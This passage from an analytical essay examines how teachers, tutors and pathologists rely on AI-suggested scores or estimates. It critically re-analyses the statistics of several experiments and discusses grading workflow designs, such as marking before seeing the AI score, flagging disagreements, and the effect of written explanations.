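|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh case (fair mark 8) | 1.384 | 1.584 | 0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) | 0.003 |
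| Lenient case (fair mark 2) | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) | 0.685 |

In the harsh case, Goulas and colleagues report that the gap was 22% larger under the AI label. This is the adjusted difference of 0.300 divided by the colleague group's average of 1.384. The unadjusted difference between the two averages is 0.200, or about 14%. Comparing teachers within the same county and subject field raises the difference to 0.264, and also controlling for characteristics such as age, education and experience raises it to 0.300.

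Adjusting the results of a randomised experiment is legitimate because it can correct for chance differences between the groups and often makes the estimate more precise. But here it increases the estimate by half, so readers should know both figures. The paper gives no p-value for the unadjusted difference. If its standard error is close to that of the 0.264 estimate, about 0.115, the p-value would be around 0.08. The evidence that the label matters in the harsh case is still reasonably good, but its strength depends partly on the adjustment.

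The researchers registered the study in advance, which limits their freedom to choose an analysis after seeing the results. However, the public registration, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), describes a simpler plan. It lists 600 teachers in two groups, one with a human first grader and one with an AI, and the planned outcome is how close teachers' marks are to the first grader's. It does not mention separate harsh and lenient groups or list the controls.

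The change of outcome measure matters little, because any mark between the proposed 5 and the fair mark gets closer to one as it moves away from the other. Splitting the results by the direction of the error matters more. Averaged over both directions, the AI label adds only about 0.10 points to the gap, with a standard error of roughly 0.14 if the two estimates are independent. The single comparison of AI and human labels described in the registration would probably have found no clear effect.

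### How secure is the difference between harsh and lenient errors?

The result for lenient scores is too imprecise to rule out an effect of the AI label. Its confidence interval runs from −0.627 to 0.412, which includes the 0.300 found for harsh scores. Teachers might have corrected a lenient score more or less when it was attributed to an AI than when it was attributed to a colleague.

A significant result in one case and a non-significant result in the other do not prove that the two cases differ. The adjusted estimates are 0.41 points apart. If they are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.28, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Goulas and colleagues tested the difference directly by putting both cases into one regression, and report that it was statistically significant. The two calculations can both be correct, because the two sets of teachers came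 from the same counties and the estimates may not be independent. But the evidence that the cases differ is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the AI label on harsh scores.

Monash University's headline, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, goes well beyond these results. In the experiment, teachers deferred more to AI than to a colleague only when the score was too low, and they rated the AI less favourably than the colleague.

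### Much of the error survived under either label

Teachers were supposed to correct a three-point error. In the harsh case, the average gap between their scores and the fair mark was 46% of that error under the colleague's label and 53% under the AI label. In the lenient case, the figures were 64% and 60%. Even with a checklist, teachers who thought a colleague had given the score were, on average, still far from the fair mark.

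If every teacher had either accepted the 5 or corrected it fully, 46 out of 100 in the harsh case would have accepted a colleague's 5, and 53 would have accepted the AI's. The adjusted estimate raises the AI figure to 56. The AI label would therefore account for 7 to 10 more teachers in every 100 leaving the score alone.

The teachers may not have behaved like that, because the same averages could arise if nearly everyone gave a 6 or a 7. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* says that the AI label substantially reduced the likelihood of correction, but a difference in averages cannot show how many teachers corrected the score. The paper also describes clusters of marks at the "benchmark grade" and treats them as evidence of anchoring, but elsewhere it uses "benchmark" for the fair mark. Clusters at the fair mark would mean that many teachers had fully corrected the score. Goulas and colleagues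 have deposited the anonymised data, so other researchers can count how many teachers kept the 5.

The experiment also had no group that marked the exercise without seeing a score, so the proposed 5 may not have caused all of the gap. A teacher might think one answer was more important than the others, or be reluctant to give a struggling student 2 out of 10. Several teachers commented that they consider illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances when they grade. Such leniency could explain why the gap was larger in the lenient case under both labels.

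The experiment measures the difference that the AI label makes, but without a group of unaided teachers it can't measure the total effect of a proposed score. The label's relative importance therefore depends on an unknown unaided gap. If that gap averaged 1.0 in the harsh case, a colleague's 5 would have added 0.384 to it and the AI's 5 would have added 0.584, about one and a half times as much. If the unaided gap were only 0.2, the two scores would have added 1.184 and 1.384, and the AI's effect would have been just 17% larger.

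The gap ignores the direction of errors, but this is less of a concern. A teacher who gives a 10 to an exercise worth 8 adds to the gap without deferring to the 5. The results held when Goulas and colleagues included the direction of each error, when they excluded marks above the fair mark, and when they moved the fair mark up or down by a point in case teachers could reasonably disagree about it.

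### Which teachers deferred most?

In the harsh case, the AI label had the largest effect on humanities teachers (an extra gap of 0.533 points), teachers who rated their technological literacy highly (0.486), those under 51 (0.463) and those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.442). The effect was small and not statistically significant among science and mathematics teachers, those who rated their technological literacy lower, older teachers and those with only a bachelor's degree. In the lenient case, the label had no significant effect on any group.

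Goulas and colleagues advise interpreting these differences cautiously because some of the confidence intervals overlap, including those for age. As a rough calculation, if the two age groups were the same size, an overall effect of 0.300 would imply an effect of about 0.14 among older teachers. The groups would then differ by about 0.33, with a standard error of around 0.2, so the difference could plausibly be due to chance.

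The researchers also examined nine characteristics, so a pattern could have appeared by chance. They found no significant variation by teaching experience, although experience usually rises with age. The median teacher rated their own technology skills at 4 on a scale from −5 to 5, so many teachers in the "low" technology group probably considered themselves reasonably competent.

Younger, more educated and technologically confident teachers showed the largest estimated effects, but the data do not firmly establish that they differ from other teachers. The Monash press pages overstate this result by saying that these groups were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. Even if the groups do differ, each group's effect is measured against its own response to a colleague's grade, so a large effect could mean that the group defers heavily to AI or that it is unusually willing to correct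 colleagues.

All the participants were working teachers, with about twenty years of experience on average, so the study says little about how trainees would respond.

### Did teachers defer because they thought the AI was able?

Goulas and colleagues offer an explanation for the harsh result. After entering their marks, teachers rated whoever had given the 5 on ability, fairness, intent, responsibility and how well they understood the reasons for the score, using a scale from −5 to 5. The researchers then used mediation analysis, which splits the effect of the label into a part that runs through one of these ratings and a part that does not:

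$$\text{total effect} = a\,b + c'$$

Here $a$ is the effect of the AI label on the rating, $b$ is the change in the gap associated with each extra point of the rating, and $c'$ is the remaining effect of the label.

The part of the label's effect that runs through the ability rating ($a\,b$) was 0.218, which the researchers report as about 73% of the effect. They divided by 0.300, the estimate from the main analysis, but the two parts in the mediation analysis add up to 0.342, which makes the share about 64%. By the same method, perceived responsibility accounts for about 42%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the researchers tested each rating separately, and teachers who thought a grader was able also tended to think it was responsible.

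A more serious problem is that the researchers' explanation conflicts with the teachers' ratings. They take the ability result to mean that the AI label made the grader seem more competent, and that teachers therefore corrected less of the error. But they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both the harsh and the lenient case.

Suppose, for example, that teachers rate the AI's ability one point lower than a colleague's ($a = -1$), and each extra point of perceived ability adds 0.2 to the gap ($b = 0.2$). The AI label should then reduce the gap by 0.2 through perceived ability, because teachers defer less to a grader they think is less able. But the reported effect is positive, which is possible with a negative $a$ only if $b$ is also negative. That would mean teachers who thought less of the grader left more of its error in place.

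Goulas and colleagues report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague even in the harsh case, though the difference was smaller than in the lenient case. They suggest that harshness made the AI look competent, and Megalokonomou makes the same argument on the Monash Business School page: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." But the paper also reports that teachers' ratings of the AI did not change between the two cases. Their ratings of the colleague did, apparently because they thought better of a lenient colleague than of a harsh one. This suggests that the difference shrank because teachers penalised a harsh colleague rather than because they gave a harsh AI extra credit.

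Megalokonomou gives a different account in an interview with Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. She says that teachers rated the AI as less competent, fair and accountable, but deferred to it anyway. She adds that distrust did not make them more vigilant and that "if anything, it went the other way". Her account fits the ratings better, but it doesn't explain why the teachers deferred.

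Teachers rated the grader only after marking, which kept the rating question from influencing their marks. But a teacher who had just left a low mark in place may have rated the grader more highly to justify that decision, in which case the mark affected the rating rather than the reverse. An unmeasured trait, such as a general reluctance to overrule others, could also affect both. Goulas and colleagues therefore call the analysis suggestive. The effect of the label on the marks does not depend on this analysis, because the researchers assigned the labels at random.

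### From a checklist to real marking

The checklist made the error easy to find, so the experiment mostly tested whether teachers would overrule a score they could see was wrong. In ordinary marking, teachers first have to notice the error, without each part already marked right or wrong. They may also be tired or working from a vague rubric. Goulas and colleagues argue that experts who leave visible errors uncorrected are even less likely to catch subtle ones, and that total uncorrected error would probably be higher in ordinary marking.

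The AI label would not necessarily matter more in essay marking than in the checklist task. If 70 of 100 teachers would miss a badly wrong essay score whoever had made it, the label could affect only whether the other 30 overrule it. If it stopped 7% of those 30, it would change the result for about two teachers, compared with seven in the checklist task. But teachers who are unsure of their own judgement might rely more on a system that they expect to be consistent. The larger effect among humanities teachers is compatible with this, though they also had a checklist.

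The errors in the experiment resemble those of current models. A score of 5 for both strong and weak work is an extreme version of the tendency to score toward the middle in the OpRaise essay test. If the asymmetry carries over, an AI label would mainly harm the students with the best work. However, the Greek teachers faced an error equivalent to 30 points out of 100, much larger than the average error in that test. Smaller errors do less damage, but teachers can more easily accept them as a reasonable difference of opinion.

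Teachers may also try harder with real students than they did in the survey, which took a median of about seven minutes and offered only a 50-cent donation to charity as a reward. A teacher marking her own class knows the students and may have to defend the grade. Students can also complain, especially about low marks. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025), a study of AI tools in secondary schools, reports that many students questioned the AI's scores, particularly when a low grade came with positive comments, and that teachers often stepped in. Complaints give teachers a second chance to notice harsh errors, which they corrected less often under the AI label. This is less likely to help in an exam where students see only a final grade.

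Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average. Reading scans differs from marking schoolwork in many ways, but the result is a reason not to assume that teachers usually defer to AI scores.

Every proposed score in the Greek experiment was wrong, so any deference counted as a mistake. In ordinary use many scores would be right, and teachers who followed them more readily might mark more accurately overall. Researchers would have to give the same teachers both right and wrong scores to test this. Each teacher had only one exercise, so the experiment also couldn't show whether repeated use changes how teachers respond. They might learn to distrust a system after catching several errors,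 or stop checking it after a long run of good scores.

The sample may also have affected the result. The teachers' average age was 49, compared with 40 for Greek schoolteachers in general, and 8% had a doctorate, compared with about 2% nationally. The label had more effect on younger teachers and on those with higher degrees. If those subgroup differences are real, the sample's older age would lower the average effect, and its larger share of doctorates would raise it.

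*How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025), a registered follow-up by the same researchers, would fill some of these gaps. They plan to recruit about 1,500 teachers and give each of them several exercises. Each exercise will come with no AI score, an AI score, or an AI score with a short rationale, and some of the scores will be wrong. The registration gives no results.

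Another registered experiment, *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026), also reports no results. In it, 3,000 teachers would each mark one real handwritten script. A third would work without AI, a third would have an ordinary chatbot, and the rest would have an assistant that the researchers designed to be either fair or harsh. Comparing teachers who had the harsh assistant with those who had no AI would show how much a harsh AI lowers marks in total, which the earlier 2026 experiment could not measure.

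## Are experts less easily misled than novices?

Experts tend to follow a model's advice less than novices do, so its errors mislead them somewhat less often. But they reject more of its good advice, and there is little evidence that they are better at telling good advice from bad.

If a model's score is right with probability $p$, the accuracy of a grader who sees it is

$$\text{assisted accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)\,c$$

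Here $a$ is the grader's accuracy on work the model scores correctly, and $c$ is her accuracy on work it scores wrongly. Her over-reliance is $1 - c$.

Suppose a grader working alone marks 70% of essays correctly, and a model scores 80% correctly. When she can see the model's scores, she is right on 95% of the essays it scores correctly and 35% of the others. Her assisted accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.83, so she marks 13 more essays per 100 correctly than she did alone. But the model is wrong on 20 of those 100 essays. If her unaided accuracy on those 20 was also 70%, she marked 14 of them correctly alone and marks only 7 correctly with the model's scores, so she catches half as many of the model's mistakes even though her overall accuracy is higher.

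The loss is smaller if the model's mistakes are on essays that people also find hard. A grader who would have marked only 9 of the 20 correctly by herself loses 2 of them instead of 7.

Suppose an expert is right on 55% of the essays the model scores wrongly and 95% of those it scores correctly. Her assisted accuracy would be 0.87. If she also distrusted the model's correct scores, and was right on only 85% of those essays, her accuracy would fall to 0.79, even though the model's errors misled her no more often. That is below the 0.83 of the more trusting grader.

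### Tutors and online participants judging praise

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured these quantities in 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants read short replies in which tutors praised a student for solving a maths problem, and decided whether the praise was effective. Effective praise is specific and credits the student's effort instead of ability, so "good job" does not qualify. Two experienced tutors had already judged the replies, and a learning scientist had settled their disagreements.

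After a short training module, each participant judged 20 replies in each of five conditions. One had no AI, one showed only the AI's verdict, and the other three added explanations. The verdicts came from a 2023 version of GPT-4. The researchers chose the replies so that the AI was right on 16 of every 20. They also made sure its first five verdicts were right so that participants would not lose confidence in it, which may have made people trust it more.

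The table shows the share of replies that participants judged correctly without AI and with the verdict alone.

| | Tutors, no AI | Tutors, AI verdict | Online participants, no AI | Online participants, AI verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies the AI got right | 0.749 | 0.794 | 0.777 | 0.866 |
| Replies the AI got wrong | 0.484 | 0.340 | 0.464 | 0.245 |
| All replies | 0.696 | 0.703 | 0.714 | 0.742 |

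When graders saw only the AI's verdict and it was wrong, tutors misgraded 66.0% of replies and online participants misgraded 75.5% (over-reliance). Without AI, the same tutors misgraded 51.6% of such replies and the same online participants 53.6%. Each condition had only four wrong verdicts, so seeing them added about half a mistake for the average tutor and nearly one for the average online participant.

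The formula reproduces the bottom row. For tutors who saw the AI's verdict, it gives 0.8 × 0.794 + 0.2 × 0.340 = 0.703. When the AI was right, its verdict raised the online participants' accuracy by 9 percentage points and the tutors' by less than 5. The AI was right four times as often as it was wrong, so the online participants gained more overall even though they were misled more often. Neither group matched the AI's accuracy of 0.8.

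Chen and colleagues describe this as novices relying on the AI too much and experts too little. The difference between the groups is in the same direction in all four AI conditions, but it is less certain than they imply. The wrong verdicts raised the online participants' error rate by 7.5 points more than the tutors', and the standard error of that difference is probably around 5 or 6 points. The researchers also tested whether AI help improved one group's overall accuracy more than the other's and found no significant difference (p = 0.34).

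### Did the tutors recognise bad advice?

The tutors seem to have been misled less because they agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. They agreed with 79% of its right verdicts and 66% of its wrong ones, a gap of 13 points. The online participants agreed with 87% and 75%, a gap of 11 points. If the tutors had been much better at recognising bad advice, their gap would have been clearly larger.

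Whether being this sceptical makes graders more accurate depends on how good the model is. If both groups kept behaving as they did here, the tutors would be the more accurate group only when the AI was right less than 57% of the time. People would probably be more suspicious of a model that bad, so the real threshold could be different, but it is well below the AI's 80% accuracy in this experiment.

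The tutors also had no advantage without AI. They judged 70% of replies correctly and the online participants 71%, while calling every reply effective would have scored 65%. On the replies that the AI got wrong, both groups did slightly worse than chance. An expert is unlikely to catch a model's mistake that she would have made herself.

It is also unclear whether the AI's mistakes were mostly harsh or lenient, a distinction that mattered in the Greek experiment. According to the paper, each condition included three good replies the AI had rejected and one poor reply it had accepted. But GPT-4's published accuracy figures imply that it rejected only about 7 good replies in the whole collection and accepted about 18 poor ones. Five conditions with three wrongly rejected replies each would need 15. Either participants saw some replies more than once, or the paper reverses the two kinds of error.

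The task resembles grading in that participants applied written criteria to a student-facing text, saw a model's judgement and made the final decision. But without AI they spent only about seven seconds on each reply, and they chose between two answers, so they could not show the partial anchoring that may be the more common problem in marking. Chen and colleagues caution that essay grading may pose different challenges.

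### What makes someone an expert?

The tutors were 22 years old on average and had professional training in tutoring, which is different from years of marking experience. Studies call people "experts" for knowing the subject, having marked a lot or being used to AI, and each kind of expertise could have a different effect on how much graders rely on AI.

Subject knowledge helps a grader see that an answer is wrong. A physicist can spot a false step in a derivation even if the model has given it full credit. But if she has never used the mark scheme, she may not know whether the rest of the answer deserves 2 points or 4, and she may well rely on the model's score to decide.

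Graders get that sense of the standard from marking experience. The Beijing experts had plenty of experience and, unlike the tutors, were far more accurate than the novices before seeing any scores. Their more selective revisions are the best sign so far that experts can pick out good advice, though only five people took part.

Experienced teachers usually also know their subject well, so it is difficult to tell whether experience or subject knowledge protects them from being misled. In Greece, the estimated effect of the AI label was larger for humanities teachers, which would fit the idea that working in subjects with clearer answers helps, but the subgroup differences were uncertain.

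Familiarity with AI could make teachers either more or less easily misled. A teacher who knows that models pull marks toward the middle has a reason to recheck the best and worst essays. But a teacher who uses a chatbot every day to write emails and finds it reliable may assume that it marks equally well. The Greek teachers who rated their technological literacy highly showed one of the largest estimated effects of the AI label, which suggests that confidence with technology does not guarantee skill in checking it. However, they were rating their literacy in technology generally, not their knowledge of how models make marking errors.

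A school choosing someone to check a model's scores could therefore choose badly if it goes by job title or years of service. It would learn more by having candidates grade work with known reference scores, including some that the model got wrong, and measuring $a$ and $c$ for each person.

### Anchoring in experienced teachers without AI

Teachers were prone to anchoring before schools had AI grading. Dünnebier, Gräsel and Krolak-Schwerdt (2009) gave teachers different information about a student's earlier performance before asking them to assess the student's work. Tobisch and Dresel (2016) report in *Herkunftsbezogene Disparitäten bei Lehrkrafturteilen* that the teachers' assessments shifted toward that information. Schmidt, Bohrer and Merk (2022), in *Two Studies, one Result*, cite the same experiment as evidence that expertise does not necessarily prevent anchoring.

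Unlike a random number, earlier marks give some information about a student, so a teacher forecasting next year's grade would be right to use them. But the mark for a particular piece of work should depend only on that work.

Schmidt and colleagues found anchoring in student teachers too, in two experiments with 68 and 233 participants. The tasks involved choosing or judging sample sizes in research, not marking. Neither experiment included experienced teachers, so the results do not show whether student teachers anchor more than experienced ones.

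Strahl, Jansen and colleagues compared student teachers and experienced teachers more directly in *Context counts*, which tested whether the quality of surrounding texts affects how teachers assess a piece of writing. The surrounding texts' quality biased both groups' assessments. The comparison included 136 student teachers and 91 experienced teachers, many more than the Beijing study. This is a context effect rather than anchoring on a number, but it suggests that experienced teachers can still be influenced by things other than the work itself, even when they have relevant criteria to apply.

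Tobisch and Dresel describe research that may help explain why. Experienced teachers can switch between quick judgements based on categories and slower ones based on the individual student. They tend to judge quickly when forming a first impression and more carefully when they have to predict something about a student. Student teachers lack the experience to judge quickly, so they mostly use the slower kind of judgement.

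None of that research involved AI scores, but it points to a possible risk in co-grading. An experienced teacher may read an essay carefully when she has to score it herself, but rely on a quick impression when asked whether an AI score of 12 looks about right. Because her impressions are usually good, she has little reason to slow down. Teachers in the same line of research looked for more information when what they knew about a student was inconsistent. A score that clashes with the essay could likewise prompt a closer look, but a plausible wrong score would not.

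Teachers' errors may also resemble the model's. Tobisch and Dresel cite several studies in which teachers rated weak students too high and strong ones too low. The models in the OpRaise essay test made the same kind of error, so a teacher who already underestimates a First-class essay could find a model's low mark for it reasonable.

Outside teaching, the evidence on expertise and anchoring is mixed. Mayer, in *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully*, notes that some earlier studies found experts less prone to anchoring than novices, while others found them equally or more prone. Such comparisons are difficult partly because experts also differ from novices in age, confidence and choice of career. Mayer avoided this problem by varying people's expertise within the experiment, before a perceptual estimation task, and reports that expertise reduced anchoring. However, a skill acquired just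 before a simple visual task may have little in common with twenty years of marking essays.

### Experience and time pressure among pathologists

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them qualified pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Participants first did this alone, then repeated it two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. The AI was a working model that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. For half the images in each round, participants had a ten-second countdown.

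The task is somewhat like marking an essay out of 100, because the pathologists judged a complicated object by eye and gave a single number, which could fall anywhere between their own estimate and the AI's.

AI help reduced the pathologists' average error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But it also led to new mistakes. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for a type of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), a pathologist who had been correct alone followed a wrong AI estimate to the wrong side. Pathologists fixed an error by following a correct AI estimate in only 29.

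The 7% is not comparable with the tutors' over-reliance rates because it is a share of all 560 estimates. Many of those gave no opportunity for this kind of mistake, because the AI was right or the pathologist was already wrong. On the other hand, some of the 38 switches may have had nothing to do with the AI, since nobody repeated the task without help to show how much estimates vary anyway.

More experienced staff relied on the AI less. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0 (keeping the original estimate) to 1 (adopting the AI's). They sorted participants into four bands, from under 5 years of experience to over 15. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each band (95% confidence interval: 0.02 to 0.09), a difference of 0.18 between the least and most experienced bands. For example, if a pathologist first estimates 40% and the AI says 60%, she would revise her estimate to 50% with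 a reliance of 0.50, but to about 46% with a reliance of 0.32.

Only two participants had under five years of experience and 15 had over 15, so the study mostly compares experienced people with very experienced ones. Participants as a whole gave the AI less weight when its estimates were poor, although they did not ignore it. But the reliance measure combines good and bad advice, so the experience result does not show that the most experienced participants were better at discounting poor estimates. As with the tutors, they may have changed their answers less whether the advice was good or bad.

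Pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, while those who were more confident in their assisted estimates relied on it more. The second pattern may arise because people feel more confident when their answer is close to the AI's. A grader's confidence after seeing an automated score is therefore poor evidence that she has checked it.

The countdown increased experts' average reliance on the AI from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference. Experts changed a correct judgement to a wrong one after seeing a wrong AI estimate 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. These mistakes were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 points compared with 19.4. Rosbach and colleagues treat this as a descriptive result, and with only 19 widely varying errors in each condition, the difference could be due to chance.

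Rosbach and colleagues also cite a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues that is closer to education, in which people predicted students' performance with an AI's help. Participants with relevant knowledge were better at moving away from the AI's predictions, and those with less time stayed closer to them. An experienced teacher with sixty scripts to return by morning may therefore lose some of the protection her experience gives her.

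## Which design choices make graders rely less on wrong scores?

The surest way to stop a wrong score from influencing graders is to hide it until they have decided on a mark, but this gives up most of the time the score might have saved. Changes that sacrifice less time, such as adding explanations or making the model stricter, have weaker evidence, and researchers tested several of them on tasks other than marking. A good design must also leave graders willing to accept correct scores.

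### Marking before seeing the score

A teacher who has already given the phone essay a 1 can compare her score with the model's 3, and she knows why she chose the lower one. If she sees the 3 first, she may never form her own view, so she has nothing to compare it with.

Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026) describes a lighter version, called dual marking, from its pilots in British colleges and universities. The teacher reads the work and makes notes before opening the AI's draft feedback. She gives the tool her comments on the work and the draft, and it writes a second draft. To save time, she concentrates on the work's overall quality and anything that stands out, while the AI checks the work against the marking criteria and writes the detailed feedback.

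This division protects only the judgements she has already made. If she has noted "clear argument, thin evidence", she can challenge a generous mark for content. But if the mark scheme also gives 4 marks for structure, she has no independent view of those. To protect her judgement on every criterion, she would have to mark each one first, which is close to marking the whole essay.

Jisc calls dual marking successful, but gives no error rates or marking times. It reports that some institutions used the tools in live marking, while others tried them on past submissions. A teacher may make careful notes during a trial on old essays but skip them when facing a deadline to return new ones.

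Before the Michigan economics trial, Lu and colleagues interviewed five experienced teaching assistants in 20 hour-long sessions. The assistants first gave feedback on essays as usual, then compared their comments with the AI's. Several found that they had missed a student's mistake or overlooked a passage that met a requirement. Four of the five wanted to make their own judgements before reading the AI's, but the finished tool showed the AI's judgements from the start and relied on the assistants' self-discipline to form their own first.

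Graders who mark first may still change their marks after they see an automated score. In the Beijing experiment, all the novices marked before seeing the model's score, and four in ten of their later changes did not bring the mark closer to the reference score.

If graders mark before seeing the model's score, the time they save depends on how much they write. Say a teacher spends 6 minutes reading an essay and choosing a mark, and 4 minutes writing comments. If she marks first, the model can save her time only on the comments. If checking and editing a drafted comment takes 3 minutes, she saves 1 minute per essay. If she gives marks without comments, she saves nothing and spends extra time comparing her mark with the model's. Tom Moule, who works on AI at Jisc, accepts something like this trade, telling Times Higher Education that the benefit may be richer and more timely feedback for the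 same effort.

Jisc explains that Graide, one of the tools in the pilots, finds patterns linking features of students' work to comments the teacher has already written, then suggests those comments for similar work. It does not use a large language model. The teacher checks that the suggestions match her earlier, independent judgements. This keeps the feedback close to her own standards, but if she marked the first few answers too harshly, the tool may repeat that harshness. She could find those errors especially hard to spot because they look like her own marking.

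### Flagging disagreements without showing the score

A school can also hide the model's score from the first grader so that it cannot anchor her judgment. A second person then looks at the work only if the grader's score and the model's are far apart.

*Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (Olivos, Kamelski and Ascui-Gac, 2025) proposes this arrangement after comparing human and model marks on 70 handwritten exams. Each exam was worth 10 marks and had six questions, with answers of up to half a page. The course instructor marked four of the questions and two teaching assistants marked one each. GPT-4o and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, both now old, scored transcripts of the answers 100 times at each setting, and the researchers averaged the results.

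When the models had template answers to compare with, their total scores correlated with the human totals at 0.80 or above. Without templates, the correlations were moderate and the models gave higher scores. A disagreement flag therefore works better if someone first writes down what a good answer contains.

To find exams that need another look, the researchers use a method from medical measurement called Bland–Altman analysis. It flags an exam when

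$$|d_i - \bar{d}| > 1.96\,s_d$$

Here $d_i$ is the model's total minus the human total for exam $i$, $\bar{d}$ is the average difference, and $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. Subtracting the average allows for a model that always scores a little high. Suppose the model gives 1 mark more than the teacher on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8. The system then flags any exam on which the model's total is more than about 0.6 below the teacher's or 2.6 above it. It would flag an exam with a 6 from the teacher and a 5 from the model, but not one with a 6 from the teacher and an 8 from the model.

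This rule flags about 5% of exams (three or four in a class of 70) however good the marking is, as long as the differences follow a normal distribution. If a tired teacher marks erratically, the differences spread out, the limits widen, and the system still flags about 5%. A school would do better to correct for the average difference and then set a fixed limit based on the largest error it is willing to accept.

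Olivos and colleagues did not have anyone re-mark the flagged exams, so they could not measure how often a flag reveals a human mistake. Many flags could be false alarms. If a teacher makes a serious error on 5 of 100 essays and the model makes one on 15 others, flagging every large disagreement sends 20 essays for re-marking, and the teacher was right on 15 of them. At 10 minutes per essay, the school needs 200 extra minutes to correct five marks. A second marking of all 100 essays would take 1,000 minutes, so flagging saves time only for schools that would otherwise mark every essay twice.

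The second grader should also mark without seeing either score. If the screen shows "teacher 6, model 8", she may settle on 7 just because it lies between them.

No flag appears when the teacher and the model make the same mistake, such as giving 64 to an essay that deserves a First. This could happen often with strong essays, because models and some teachers pull marks toward the middle. Totals can also match when the errors are on different questions, for example if the model gives one mark too many on one question and the teacher gives one too many on another. Comparing each question separately would expose both errors, but marks for single questions are noisier. In the sociology exams, the correlation between human and model marks ranged from 0.45 to 0.87, depending on the question and the model.

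### Written reasons and highlighted passages

The best comparison on this question suggests that written explanations do more to increase graders' agreement with automated scores than to help them find errors. Designers often add explanations hoping that graders will notice poor reasons, but a fluent explanation can also make a wrong score more convincing.

In their experiment on tutors' praise, Chen and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation for the AI's verdict. One was a written reason, and the other highlighted the parts of the reply that the AI classified as meeting the standard for effective praise. Each participant saw the verdict alone, with each kind of explanation, and with both. The table shows how often tutors and online participants followed wrong verdicts and rejected right ones.

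| What participants saw | Wrong verdicts followed: tutors | Wrong verdicts followed: online | Right verdicts rejected: tutors | Right verdicts rejected: online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 66.0% | 75.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 65.4% | 79.2% | 20.2% | 9.9% |
| Verdict and written reason | 75.0% | 79.7% | 15.6% | 11.5% |
| All three | 71.8% | 83.9% | 16.0% | 8.3% |

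Averaged over everyone, the written reasons led participants to follow about 6 more wrong verdicts in every 100 and to reject about 3 fewer right ones. Both effects were statistically significant (p = 0.004 for each). The net effect on accuracy depends on how often the AI is right:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = p\,u - (1-p)\,o$$

Here $p$ is the share of the AI's verdicts that are right, $u$ is the drop in the share of right verdicts that people reject, and $o$ is the rise in the share of wrong verdicts that they follow. The AI was right 80% of the time in the experiment, so the change in accuracy is 0.8 × 3.2 − 0.2 × 6.1, a gain of about 1.3 percentage points. Chen and colleagues found no significant effect on accuracy, which is unsurprising for a change that small.

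If people reacted the same way to a less accurate model, written reasons would lower their accuracy once the model was right less than about 66% of the time. The models in the OpRaise test chose the same degree class as the human markers for 35% to 63% of essays. The comparison is loose, because a near miss on a 100-mark scale does less harm than a wrong yes-or-no verdict. Still, persuasive explanations are hardest to justify where a school's model makes the most mistakes.

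Highlighting had no significant effect on how often participants followed wrong verdicts or rejected right ones, but this does not show that it is harmless. Each participant saw only four wrong verdicts per condition, and with highlighting the online participants followed more of them on average, while the tutors followed slightly fewer.

Participants spent about 6 or 7 seconds on a reply when they saw only the verdict, and 10 to 13 seconds when they saw an explanation in either format. An extra 5 seconds per reply adds almost an hour and a half to grading 1,000 short replies.

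Highlighting may still help graders find relevant passages in long essays. The Michigan assistants found that searching for relevant sentences was one of the slowest parts of marking, and during the trial they used the AI's highlights to locate evidence. However, they corrected a highlight's position only 11 times across 703 essays, because it did not affect the student's score. A grader who reads only the highlighted sentences could also miss evidence that the model overlooked.

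Goulas and colleagues have registered an experiment that directly tests written reasons in marking. Some AI scores will come with a one-sentence reason and context about the task and rubric. Because the reason and the context always appear together, the experiment will not separate their effects.

### When correcting a score takes extra work

Graders can usually accept a score with one click, but to reject it they may have to choose a new mark, rewrite the comment and perhaps justify the change. The extra effort could tempt them to accept doubtful scores.

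In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of extra work in an experiment outside education. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific and had each check ten figures for companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Each figure appeared with the relevant table from the company's report and a statement that it came from an AI, but the researchers had chosen the figures themselves, including the wrong ones.

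Participants marked each figure as correct or incorrect. A randomly chosen half also had to enter the correct value for each figure they marked incorrect. This group missed more of the incorrect figures, as the researchers had predicted, but also rejected fewer correct ones.

These effects roughly cancelled out. The group that had to enter a value was right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for the other group, and the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues controlled for other factors. The abstract mentions only the harm, so it gives a gloomier picture than the results. Part of the benefit may come from one unusual case, a correct figure from a BlackBerry report that was so hard to verify without specialist knowledge that only 21% of participants judged it correctly. Someone who wrongly doubted that figure might have accepted it just to avoid looking for a replacement.

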